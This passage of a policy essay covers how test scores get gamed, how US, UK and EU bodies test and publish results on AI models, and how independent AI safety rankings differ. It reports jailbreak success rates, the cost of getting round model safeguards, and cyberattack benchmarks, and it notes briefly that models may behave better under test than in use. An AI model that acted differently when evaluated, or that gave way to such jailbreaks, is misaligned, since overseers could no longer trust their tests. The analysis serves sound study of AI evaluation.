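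Testing more hazards costs money and requires the tester to decide how much each one counts. In the two-hazard example, suppose the regulator tests both but mistakenly gives one twice the weight of the other. A firm seeking the highest score would spend 8 units on that hazard and 2 on the other. Total protection would be about 4.2, a little below the best possible 4.5 but well above the 3.2 that results when the regulator leaves one hazard out. So a broad test with poor weights can still be much better than a narrow one, though firms may neglect any hazard it omits.

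Testing one thing at random can cost less than testing everything. IIHS tests the strength of each car's roof on only one side, and according to the journalist Kelsey Mays, it picks the side at random. A maker therefore has to strengthen both sides. If the regulator in the two-hazard example tested one hazard at random and published the score, a firm seeking the highest average score would split its effort evenly, as it would if the regulator tested both.

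A ranking can undermine random testing. Suppose four firms compete only for first place, each with 10 units of effort to spend on two hazards. Three split their effort evenly, so each scores √5, or 2.2, whichever hazard the regulator picks. The fourth spends all 10 units on one hazard, so half the time it comes first with √10, or 3.2, and otherwise it comes last with zero. This raises its chance of first place from one in four to one in two, but lowers its total protection across both hazards from 4.5 to 3.2. Random tests therefore work better with a pass mark or a score than with a prize for coming first.

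Keeping a test secret has other drawbacks. A firm that fails a test it couldn't foresee has a stronger complaint than one that fails a published standard, especially if the result keeps its product off the market. Uncertainty can also discourage useful work, as Leitner and Williams found for banks facing secret stress-test models. Changing the test every few years avoids some of these problems, since firms can know the new rules in advance. But a new car takes years to design, and buyers can't easily compare scores from different versions of a test.

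For surgeons, a better remedy is to report results for everyone with a particular illness, not just those who had an operation, as Dranove and colleagues suggest. In the example with 100 patients, turning away the ten sickest would then raise the published death rate from 3.8% to 5.3%, so the surgeon would gain nothing by it. Such a report is a weaker measure of a surgeon's skill, because it also reflects the work of everyone else who treated the patients.

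Some states have left certain very ill patients out of the published figures, such as those whose hearts cannot pump enough blood after a heart attack. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons then became less reluctant to treat these patients. But the figures no longer show how well a hospital cares for them.

### Giving the score less weight

When a test is hard to fix, whoever uses its results can rely on them less. Frankel and Kartik show how much less in a simple model. An evaluator wants to give each firm a rating that matches its true quality but sees only a score. Firms can inflate their scores, some more easily than others, and they do so more when the rating depends more on the score. If w is the weight the evaluator gives to the score, then

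score = quality + w × gaming ability

and

rating = w × score.

Suppose that quality and gaming ability are unrelated, that each varies around an average of zero, and that each has a variance of 1. The average squared gap between the rating and the true quality is then

error = (1 − w)² + w⁴.

The (1 − w)² comes from ignoring part of the real differences between firms, and the w⁴ comes from gaming.

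| Weight on the score | How the evaluator chooses it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | Assumes nobody will game it | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting to the latest data | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Allows for how firms will respond | 0.29 |

An evaluator who takes the scores at face value does no better than one who ignores them. One who notices the gaming and keeps re-estimating how much weight to give the scores eventually settles on 0.68, the best weight for the data produced under it. But a weight of 0.59 works better overall, because lowering the weight slightly does little harm to the rating and reduces the gaming.

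The last step brings only a small gain here, but Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be very large when the firms with the worst products are also the best at gaming. This could happen if online sellers who skimp on quality are also the most willing to buy fake reviews. A ranking is most at risk when some firms game much more than others, because if all firms were equally good at gaming, their scores would rise by the same amount and their order would stay the same.

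The main difficulty is keeping to the lower weight. At 0.59, firms game less, so the scores become more reliable, and the new data would justify a weight of 0.74. If the evaluator then raises the weight, the gaming returns. Competing evaluators find it especially hard to keep the weight low, because each one can make its own ratings more accurate by using the scores fully. The model also treats all the firms' efforts to raise their scores as gaming. If some of that effort makes products safer, as it did on the driver's side of the RAV4, a lower weight discourages those improvements too.

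An agency that publishes exact scores can't control how much weight others give them. It might treat a two-point lead as unimportant, but a newspaper can still print a league table and a manufacturer can still advertise that it came first. If the agency wants such leads to matter less, it may have to publish only broad grades or a pass, and firms will then concentrate on reaching the cutoffs.

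## What governments test in AI models, and what they publish

Regulators of drugs, cars and banks announce a pass, a grade or a score. The US government tests advanced AI models before release but usually announces nothing, and it keeps its standard secret. However, it has published detailed tables comparing Chinese models with named American ones. British testers publish some results for named models, and the European Union collects safety reports that stay mostly confidential.

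### Voluntary testing in the United States

Most of the published American results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently to CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its staff give a model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets.

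CAISI cannot compel a company to take part in its tests. In 2024 it signed agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to test their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer. They did not rule out publication, and in late 2024 the US and British institutes published results of their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

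More companies agreed in 2026 to submit models before release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The US administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model, under rules that include nondisclosure, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies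 may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing (section 3(c)).

A model that reaches this threshold gets more scrutiny because it could do more harm, whereas a drug that meets a regulator's standard can go on sale. Even if the government published a list of covered models, buyers could not read it as a list of products that had passed.

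### A framework that only participants have seen

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed the document to selected companies at a meeting that month. The companies could not scan or photograph it and have had to rely largely on memory, a September *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reported. The final version contained no process for reporting incidents to the public.

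Some other details have leaked. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, which only their developers can copy, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition, and it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single agency is responsible for it.

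The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

This is more secretive than drug regulation. A drug company can read the statute, regulations and guidance before it designs a trial, but a small AI developer that was not at the August meeting can't find out whether its next model would be covered.

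### Is this licensing?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons development on one of them, Fable 5. Few other details were public. Anthropic restored Fable some weeks later with tighter restrictions. A commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

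On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Critics with very different politics have called this licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime. An analysis in Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully create a licence without authority from Congress, and predicts that the courts would block any attempt. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew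 the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a position in between, arguing that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI" but that a mandatory regime would need the government benchmark.

Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, approval regulation requires both compulsory tests and a veto that depends on their results. In June the government used export controls on Anthropic as something close to a veto. But the classified benchmark was not due until August, and no public evidence shows that either intervention was based on tests the company had been required to run. That looks more like an emergency power than drug approval. If officials now base their decisions on the 30-day reviews, and developers believe they can't refuse, the arrangement would meet the definition in practice, but outsiders can't check this because the framework is secret.

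### Auditors and bills

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with the president, who asked them for "tremendous self-policing". In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. Neither deadline requires anyone to publish an audit.

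In June a House committee unanimously advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The debate reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) was about money and staff. Legal status would make the centre harder to close, but would not in itself require it to publish anything.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three broader proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to approval regulation because developers would need permission to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These powers would give officials much more information,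 but would not by themselves require officials to report a model's score.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but she has argued for it partly on grounds of openness. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her as saying that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A regulator could meet that standard by publishing its rules and decisions but no scores. If Congress wants comparisons between models, it will probably have to ask for them separately, as it did for cars in 1972.

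### Chinese models beside American ones

CAISI's one instruction to publish is in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, and it covers evaluations of advanced Chinese models. The first, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The commerce secretary said of the results that "American AI dominates".

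These reports also rank American models, though CAISI may not have intended that. In December 2025 it published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a table that put the best score on each benchmark in bold. Kimi had the best score on one of the two mathematics tests. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 46.9%, a comparison that anyone choosing between the two American companies could use.

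CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detailed figures. The table gives some of its scores, as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's software) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
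| PortBench (programming, private test) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public test) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

The best American model depends on the benchmark. Mythos Preview is far ahead on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 leads by 4.9 points on the hacking puzzles. If the margins CAISI prints are standard errors, as they are in its charts, GPT-5.5's lead is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

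The two programming tests show why a government might want private tests. GLM-5.2 trails the best American model by 14 points on the public test and by 38 on the private one. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on an "uncontaminated" test, whose questions had not leaked into the training data. The public and private tests also measure somewhat different skills, so leaked questions may explain only part of the gap.

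CAISI also combines the benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The calculation finds the values that best fit all the results, much as an examiner might estimate pupils' ability from papers of different difficulty. On the published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, so it could rank models by capability whenever it wanted.

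A ranking by capability does not show which models are safer. A high ExploitBench score makes a model more attractive to a company that wants to find holes in its own software, but more worrying to someone concerned about criminals. CAISI also ran the capability tests on American models with some safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do, so the scores do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

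### The unnamed leaders in the Kimi K3 report

The next comparison came in July 2026, when the British and US institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The assessment gave the results for the leading American models as an average, without naming the models.

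| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack: steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench: tasks with full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the top American models were unnamed. They averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while the best of the three in the GLM report scored 57.2%, so they can't be the same three unless the testers changed their methods. GLM-5.2's score rose by three points between the two reports, so the methods may have changed a little, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The unnamed group almost certainly includes a stronger model.

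The average supports the report's main finding that Kimi K3 was well behind, but it doesn't show any difference between American companies. Two models that both scored 76.2% would give the same average as one with 95.2% and another with 57.2%. The average step count also understates the risk, because Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

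### When did CAISI stop publishing?

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again, arguing that its published findings helped American researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

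The GLM-5.2 assessment came next. It is dated 8 July but cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it later. The Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July and was updated on 12 August. According to the Associated Press story, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre was still not publishing in November.

The most likely explanation is that the June pause applied mainly to reviews of American models, and that reports on Chinese models continued for another two months because of the instruction to publish them. Officials may instead have lifted the pause briefly. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

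### British results, some of them named

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body with about eight times CAISI's budget but no power to stop a release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 models and mostly presents the results together. For example, the report shows that models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Readers can learn how quickly the technology is advancing but not which developer has the safest model.

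UK AISI shares most of its detailed findings privately with developers and other parts of government. It has said that developers could manipulate the tests if they knew the methods, and that some results contain commercial secrets or information that would help an attacker. Private reporting also lets a developer fix a weakness before criminals learn of it. The institute has also said that it does not aim to certify any model as safe.

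Despite these reasons, the institute has named models. In one set of published results, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. A ranking based on these results, which a newspaper could easily produce, would be unreliable because each model made only ten attempts. If the two models were equally good and shared nine successes between them, a split of six to three or wider would happen by chance about 37% of the time.

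UK AISI has made useful broader comparisons. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that Moonshot's model matched an earlier Anthropic model, released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks. The institute had previously estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Governments can use that gap to estimate how long they have before a dangerous capability becomes available to anyone with enough computers, and they can act on the estimate without knowing which American company is ahead.

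### Reports to Brussels and "similarly safe" models

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under its safety chapter, a developer assesses a model for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release, but does not have to wait for the office's approval.

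The public sees much less than the AI Office, because developers publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office will collect reports on competing models, but each developer chooses many of its own tests, so, like the drug regulator, the office may have results that can't be compared directly.

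The code reduces some duties, such as bringing in independent outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not introduce a materially different kind of danger, and its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the earlier model's, since higher scores would mean more capability and so potentially more risk. The earlier model must generally have had a full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared.

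This resembles substantial equivalence, the US test for many medical devices, and it reveals equally little about how rival products compare. The developer has to know the earlier model in detail, so it will usually choose one of its own.

The FDA decides whether a device qualifies, whereas an AI developer makes that judgement itself and explains it to the AI Office. A device must also be as effective as its predecessor, but under the European code an AI model can qualify even if it is much less capable than the older one, because the code is meant to limit danger, not to ensure value for money.

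### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

A formal licence for AI might not solve these problems. Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make drug approval workable and doubt that advanced AI meets them.

One difficulty is deciding what the regulator has approved. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients can be combined, but an AI model can change after approval through further training or become more capable when someone connects it to new software tools. In UK AISI's tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before, so a test of the earlier version would have understated what the model could do.

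A model can also be dangerous before its release because thieves could copy it, whereas there is little risk that anyone will steal and use a failed drug. A regulator that acts only at the point of sale may therefore act too late. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring permission for some large training runs as well.

Deciding what to test is also harder for AI than for drugs. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to measure it and estimate its probability. Nobody has an equally well-established list of the harms that AI might cause. Carpenter and Ezell compare the problem with bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better during a test than they do in use, a problem that doesn't arise when testing drugs for liver damage.

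Regulators would also need to see what developers are doing. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles with follow-up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. A developer might conceal a new model or build it abroad, although the largest models are harder to hide because they need enormous computing power. That requirement also keeps the number of developers small, which helps a regulator.

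Despite these difficulties, Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI and argue for experimenting. Drug regulation developed alongside better clinical trials and medical professions that could monitor drugs in use, and AI regulation could develop in a similar way. Governments could start with other rules, such as requirements to report test results, and use what they learn to design better tests and perhaps, later, an approval system.

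That answer is reasonable for a veto, since a regulator can block a model over one clearly unacceptable danger. It is less convincing for a safety ranking, which requires weighing every danger against the others, including those nobody has thought to test for.

### Which reasons for silence apply to AI

Drug regulators often have no common test, but CAISI has many that it can give to any number of models, usually at far lower cost than a clinical trial. Lack of evidence therefore better explains why there is no overall safety ranking than why scores are not published. Fear of runs, which matters for banks, does not explain either.

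National security is a stronger reason, but it justifies withholding a benchmark's tasks better than withholding its scores. Publishing the tasks in a classified benchmark could help attackers and let developers train for the test, while a score reveals much less. In July CAISI published ExploitBench scores for three named American models. Just before Moonshot was due to let anyone download Kimi K3, the two governments also announced that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. A score might help criminals find the most useful model, but officials evidently accepted that risk when the model was Chinese.

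Voluntary access probably explains some of the difference. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it could publish a poor result without Z.ai's goodwill. It needs the developer's help to test a closed American model before release or with its safeguards off. A developer that expects to look bad can decline, as in voluntary certification. This explanation has weakened since June, because a company that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market may not feel free to refuse. Shortly before the pause, OpenAI also called for CAISI to be strengthened, so at least one major developer did not seem eager to avoid its tests.

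The law matters mainly through the tasks it gives agencies. The executive order calls for classified tests and nondisclosure of what developers share, and it creates no duty to inform buyers. By contrast, the Action Plan asked for public reports on Chinese models, and CAISI produced them. NHTSA and Germany's drug assessors also compare products because they were instructed to.

CAISI's weak position may also discourage comparisons. It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and officials recently asked it to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the administration could mute findings that the industry dislikes. Even if that never happens, staff in such a centre have little to gain from announcing that one American company's model is less safe than another's. Researchers outside government can compare the models once they are on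 sale, but usually have to test them with the safeguards on.

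## Independent AI safety rankings, and whether they push developers toward safety

Outside groups publish many of the comparisons that governments keep private. Some rank AI developers by how they manage risk, and others rank models by how they behave in tests. None of these groups can stop a release, so their rankings can make AI safer only if customers, employees or officials act on them, or if developers change their practices to avoid coming last.

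### How the AI Safety Index is made

The most prominent ranking of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the fourth edition, released in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports, published tests and a survey of the companies.

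The evidence was sorted under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities), current harms, safety frameworks (written policies for managing catastrophic risks), existential safety (plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains closest to their expertise. They applied absolute standards instead of grading the companies against each other, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

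| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
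| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included | F | No |

Some of the grades depend on very small differences. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Suppose four experts graded each domain and their grades typically differed from the average by 0.7, the gap between a B and a C+. If those differences were unrelated, the standard error would be about 0.14 for each company's overall score and about 0.20 for the gap between two companies. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would then be nearly twice its standard error, while Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud would be indistinguishable from chance.

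Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so its first place doesn't depend much on how they are weighted. The weighting matters more lower in the ranking. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each earned a C− for current harms, their best domain, while xAI got an F. If the institute had left that domain out, the three companies would have scored about the same.

The index also reflects its makers' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. If all ten indicators in their domain counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the total,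 too little to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering probably helped them, since it gave the experts more evidence, but companies with good practices also have more reason to answer. Readers might reasonably be suspicious of the four that didn't answer, as in Grossman and Milgrom's theory of disclosure.

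### Companies' practices and models' behaviour

The index mostly measures what companies do and promise. Future of Life Institute staff acknowledge that companies control much of this evidence and that nobody can check all of it. For example, the index does not assess company spending on protecting models from theft, because companies seldom disclose it.

Other rankings measure how models behave, and their results can differ from the index's. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models on 20 broad types of risk, from privacy to self-replication. Anthropic's Claude models came out safest, as the index might suggest. But DeepSeek's models ranked alongside or just behind them, although DeepSeek failed in the index. A company that publishes no safety policy can still release a model that usually refuses harmful requests. The two rankings are not fully independent,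 because Yi Zeng, one of the index's seven experts, co-wrote *ForesightSafety Bench*.

Google shows the opposite pattern. It came third in the index, but one of its models did badly in a test by the non-profit research group FAR.AI. The group's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way around their safeguards. Testers found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. They found one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each.

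Rankings based on tests of model behaviour are more useful to a business choosing a model today, while rankings of company practices are more useful to an engineer choosing an employer or an official worried about future models. Neither can replace the other, and an average of the two would be hard to interpret.

### Two verdicts on Meta and Google

Even rankings of companies' practices can differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 developers for SaferAI, a non-profit. It scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

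Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the commitments in each company's policy, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also consider other evidence, such as safety research and reports on particular models. Meta's policy describes specific ways a disaster could happen and gives more detailed commitments to monitor models after release than Google DeepMind's, which relies more on vague phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta may therefore have written the better policy even if Google DeepMind did more safety work.

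Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is also fragile, at about 0.75 points before rounding. A criterion of average weight counts for about 1.5% of the total, so raising Google DeepMind's score on one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points. If the scorers had rated Google DeepMind one step higher on two such criteria, the companies would have been level.

The scores also depend on the weights. The study weights four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (reducing them with safeguards), and governance. The table shows how four companies' scores change if one area counts twice.

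| Weighting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas equal | 34.3 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Identifying risks counts twice | 32.6 | 33.0 | 21.6 | 20.8 |
| Analysing risks counts twice | 31.6 | 32.2 | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| Treating risks counts twice | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| Governance counts twice | 37.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

OpenAI ranks first in two of the five rows, and Google DeepMind passes Meta in one. These figures are calculated from rounded scores, so the smallest leads could reverse. But Anthropic and OpenAI are at least nine points ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta in every row. Giving much more weight to analysing risks could put Meta ahead of Anthropic, but not ahead of OpenAI, which scores higher than Meta in every area.

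G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's policy. A group that both advises companies and grades them may come to favour its own advice. This doesn't make G42's score wrong, and the researchers publish their reasons for every score so that readers can check.

### Fourteen models in thirteen points

Testing behaviour requires less judgement than scoring a policy, but someone still has to combine the results. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, tested 14 models for nine serious risks, such as deception, manipulation and dangerous knowledge. Each score is the percentage of safe behaviour. The overall scores are simple averages and range from 62.1 to 74.9.

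No model came first outright on more than two of the nine tests, though GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also tied for first on two others. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first overall but tied for last on manipulation, with a score of 1.1%.

The next table recalculates four models' scores in three ways. The rank among all 14 models is in brackets.

| Model | All tests equal | Manipulation counts twice | Honesty under pressure counts twice | Dangerous knowledge left out |
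|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.9 (1) | 67.5 (3) | 73.8 (1) | 72.6 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 (2) | 69.6 (1) | 70.5 (4) | 74.5 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.1 (3) | 68.2 (2) | 71.1 (3) | 73.0 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.9 (5) | 64.2 (8) | 71.3 (2) | 72.7 (3) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can rank anywhere from second to eighth depending on how the categories are weighted, and no weighting is technically correct. Someone worried about propaganda might count manipulation twice, while a bank that wants truthful answers might count honesty twice.

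Weighting the tests equally is also a choice, and it doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking. Nearly every model did well on two of the tests, with averages of about 95% and 97%, so those tests add almost the same amount to every score and hardly affect the order. Scores on the dangerous-knowledge test vary much more, from 54% to 93%, and that test alone puts Kimi first.

The choice of tests matters even more than the weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested how models respond to more ordinary harmful requests, and Kimi ranked in the lowest of four tiers. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, the order changed again when the testers used jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Meta's Llama models looked safe when asked directly but gave harmful answers several times as often under attack, and in some cases far more often than that. Claude models held up well and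 sometimes did better under attack than without it.

### How developers can raise an AI score

A developer can improve its place in a ranking of practices by writing better documents. The Future of Life Institute publishes suggestions for raising each company's grade "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a policy to protect whistleblowers. Such a policy is useful if employees can rely on it, but outside experts can confirm that it exists more easily than they can check whether managers follow it. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessments may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They cite xAI, which promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

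California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety policy. This may discourage empty promises, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to write "we may consider" instead of "we will", and the weaker wording lowers its score in SaferAI's assessment.

A developer may be able to choose which models it submits to a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, examined Chatbot Arena, a popular website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The paper found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

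If 27 versions are equally good and each one's measured rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will typically be about 10 points too high by luck alone. In practice, some versions are better than others, so part of the gain from choosing the best is real. Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer, not which are safe, but a safety ranking that let developers withhold results would have the same weakness.

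A developer can also rise in some safety rankings by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, found that scores on many safety tests were strongly correlated with models' general abilities. If the correlation is 0.9, for example, ability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores, so the safety ranking will look much like a capability ranking. A developer could then present gains in capability as progress on safety, even though a more capable model may also be more dangerous if misused.

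Later results partly support this. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models generally handled ordinary harmful requests more safely. But models built to reason at length did much worse on manipulation, averaging 11.6% compared with around 30% for other models. Tong and colleagues found that a version of DeepSeek's model adapted for long reasoning was less safe than the standard one on several measures. Advances in capability therefore raise some safety scores and lower others, which is another reason to report the scores separately.

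Removing the effect of capability from safety scores would help to show how much a developer's safety research had achieved, but it would make the scores less useful to customers, who want to know how often a model will do something harmful, whatever the reason.

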